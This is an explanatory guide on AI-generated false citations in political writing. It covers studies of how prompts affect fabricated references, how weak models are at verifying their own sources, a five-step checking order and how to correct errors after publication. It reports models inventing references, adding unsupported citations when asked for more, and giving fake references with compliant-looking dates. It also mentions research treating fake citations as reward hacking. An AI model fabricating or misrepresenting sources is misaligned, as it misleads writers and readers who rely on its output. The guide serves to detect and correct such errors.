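In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested an instruction to abstain by putting 900 questions, a third of which had no correct citation, to 12 versions of openly available models. Without the instruction, 67.7% of answers contained a citation. When the prompt added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share fell to 31.9%. The models seldom said outright that they did not know, and mostly answered without citing anything. This avoids a false source but leaves the writer with claims that still need support.

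Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation from 34.2% to 73.7% among models that had gone through post-training. Longer answers do not fully explain the increase, because asking for equally long answers without mentioning citations led to far fewer false citations. Naboulsi did not test any ChatGPT model and draws no conclusion about commercial models. Still, a writer has little to gain from demanding a fixed number of sources.

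Requiring recent sources can also backfire when a model works from memory. Zhao and colleagues asked models for five references, with and without a required range of years ending in 2025. The date requirement reduced the share their program confirmed as real from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Nearly all the references were dated within the required range, so a quick look at the years would have suggested that the models had followed the instruction.

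### Asking the model whether its source is real

If ChatGPT does not search the web, its answer to "Is this article real?" comes from the same parameters that produced the reference. The answer can still be somewhat informative, as Agrawal and colleagues found in 2023, but a model can also repeat its mistake. Rao and colleagues describe an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT invented five references on a medical topic. When asked again, it gave the same false titles with different years and identifiers.

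Kim and colleagues measured how well models judge references without looking them up. GPT-5.4 flagged 76.7% of the false references but also 22.8% of the real ones. Almost every model had the most trouble with titles a word or two away from a real one and with real papers credited to the wrong authors, which are kinds of errors language models often make. The references were mostly not the models' own inventions. A model might do worse on its own inventions, because a title that seemed likely when the model wrote it may still seem likely when the model judges it.

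A "no" is weak evidence too, especially for recent sources, which political writers often need. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. In a smaller test, rewording the question changed the same model's rate of false alarms by 10 to 37 percentage points. If the model searches and returns a page, the writer should rely on the page itself rather than the model's "yes".

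### An order of checks for a political text

None of these methods covers every kind of false source, so a person still has to check each citation before publication. The steps below start with the quickest checks and leave close reading until the checker has confirmed that the article is the right one. Their order is based on the kinds of error that researchers and reporters have found, but no trial has tested the whole sequence on political texts.

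| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the page open? | Expired and non-existent links, including many links to fabricated sources |
| 2. Is it the named article, from the named outlet? | Fabricated sources hidden behind a working link, and misdescribed sources |
| 3. Who runs the outlet? | Promotional sites posing as local news |
| 4. Does the passage say what the text claims? | Unsupported citations |
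| 5. Is any quotation exact? | Invented or altered quotations |

If the first check fails, the writer should search for the article, since a real page may have moved. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) used a similar process to check suspicious references in 2,950 papers by hand, first trying any link or identifier and then searching for the title. It counted a reference as hallucinated if the search found no such work, or found a similar one but at least two important details did not match. For a news article, the writer should search the newspaper's own archive by headline, then by subject and date in case the headline has changed. If nobody can find the article, the writer should remove the citation.

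The second check is to compare the headline, author, outlet and date with the page. A *Harrowford Courier* link that opens the school fair story would fail this check.

The writer should check an unfamiliar outlet's other articles, stated owner and domain registration date. The *Kalamazoo Beacon* would have failed this check because every story NPR found there was about the same candidate.

The fourth check takes the longest, because the writer has to find the relevant passage and compare its names, numbers and dates with the claim. The fifth is to compare each quotation with the source word for word. An AI tool's extract is not a substitute for the source. The reporter at Ars Technica relied on one and printed paraphrases as quotations. The writer should also look for copied wording that lacks quotation marks.

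People may check sources less often than they believe. Rao and colleagues cite a survey from *GhostCite* in which 87% of researchers said they always verified citations from AI, yet 42% copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. An editor can ask who opened each source, which is harder to answer carelessly than whether someone checked the footnotes.

### A briefing with 20 citations

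The table shows how many of the 20 citations in a hypothetical briefing by GPT-5.4 should pass each test on average, if the model performs as it did in the audit by Onweller and colleagues.

| Test | Measured rate | Expected number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | 100% | 20 |
| The page is on the subject | 93.7% | 18.7, or about 19 |
| The page supports the claim | 47.7% | 9.5, or 9 to 10 |

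A writer who only opens the links will find nothing wrong and publish all 20 citations, although about half don't support their claims. Also checking that each source is on the right subject removes only one, leaving about nine unsupported citations among the remaining 19. Switching models would not make it safe to skip checking whether each source supports its claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best rate in that audit, 76.8%, and even at that rate the chance that all 20 citations support their claims is about 1 in 200, if the errors are independent.

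The rates come from an automated judge's scoring of long research reports. The judge also failed citations when it was uncertain, so a human reader might accept more than ten of the 20. A short briefing based on little searching could also do better. At the 78.6% rate that GPT-5.4 reached with at most two tool calls, about 16 of the 20 citations would support their claims, leaving about four to fix. The audit did not test who ran the cited outlets or whether quotations were exact, so the third and fifth checks could find further problems.

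When a citation fails a check, the writer can look for a source that supports the claim, change the claim to match the evidence, or delete it.

### Correcting a text after publication

Some errors will get through, and they are easier to correct if the writer has kept a record of each source. The record should contain the claim, the address, the supporting passage, a saved copy of the page, the name of the person who checked it, and the date of the check. Drafts from before and after any use of AI are also worth keeping, since they could settle a dispute like the one over Australia's age-verification report.

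The saved copy matters because real pages disappear. Rao and colleagues cite Pew's finding that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some time between 2013 and 2023 were no longer accessible. A writer who saves a page in a public archive can later prove that a dead link once led to a real page. Zittrain and colleagues proposed a service for this purpose, Perma.cc, after finding that more than 70% of the web addresses cited in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the original material.

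A correction should state which source was false, what replaced it, and whether the claim has changed. If the writer replaces the footnote without saying so, people who saved or quoted the first version will not know that anything was wrong. Readers may still believe the claim if the notice mentions only the source, so the notice should also say if the claim has no other support.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an overstated rate of false references in AI survey papers. Its first version put the rate at 17%. After rereading the reference lists of 50 papers from their source files, the researchers reduced it to about 0.14% and explained that the first figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the citations. They kept the old data online, marked it as superseded, and published a record that links the results of the two versions.

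A campaign or government office can do the same on a smaller scale by dating the correction, placing it at the top of the document and keeping the earlier version available. If the false source contained an accusation, the old version should carry the correction too, so nobody can read or share the accusation without it. The publisher should also write to anyone it knows relied on the text, such as a parliamentary committee that cited it.
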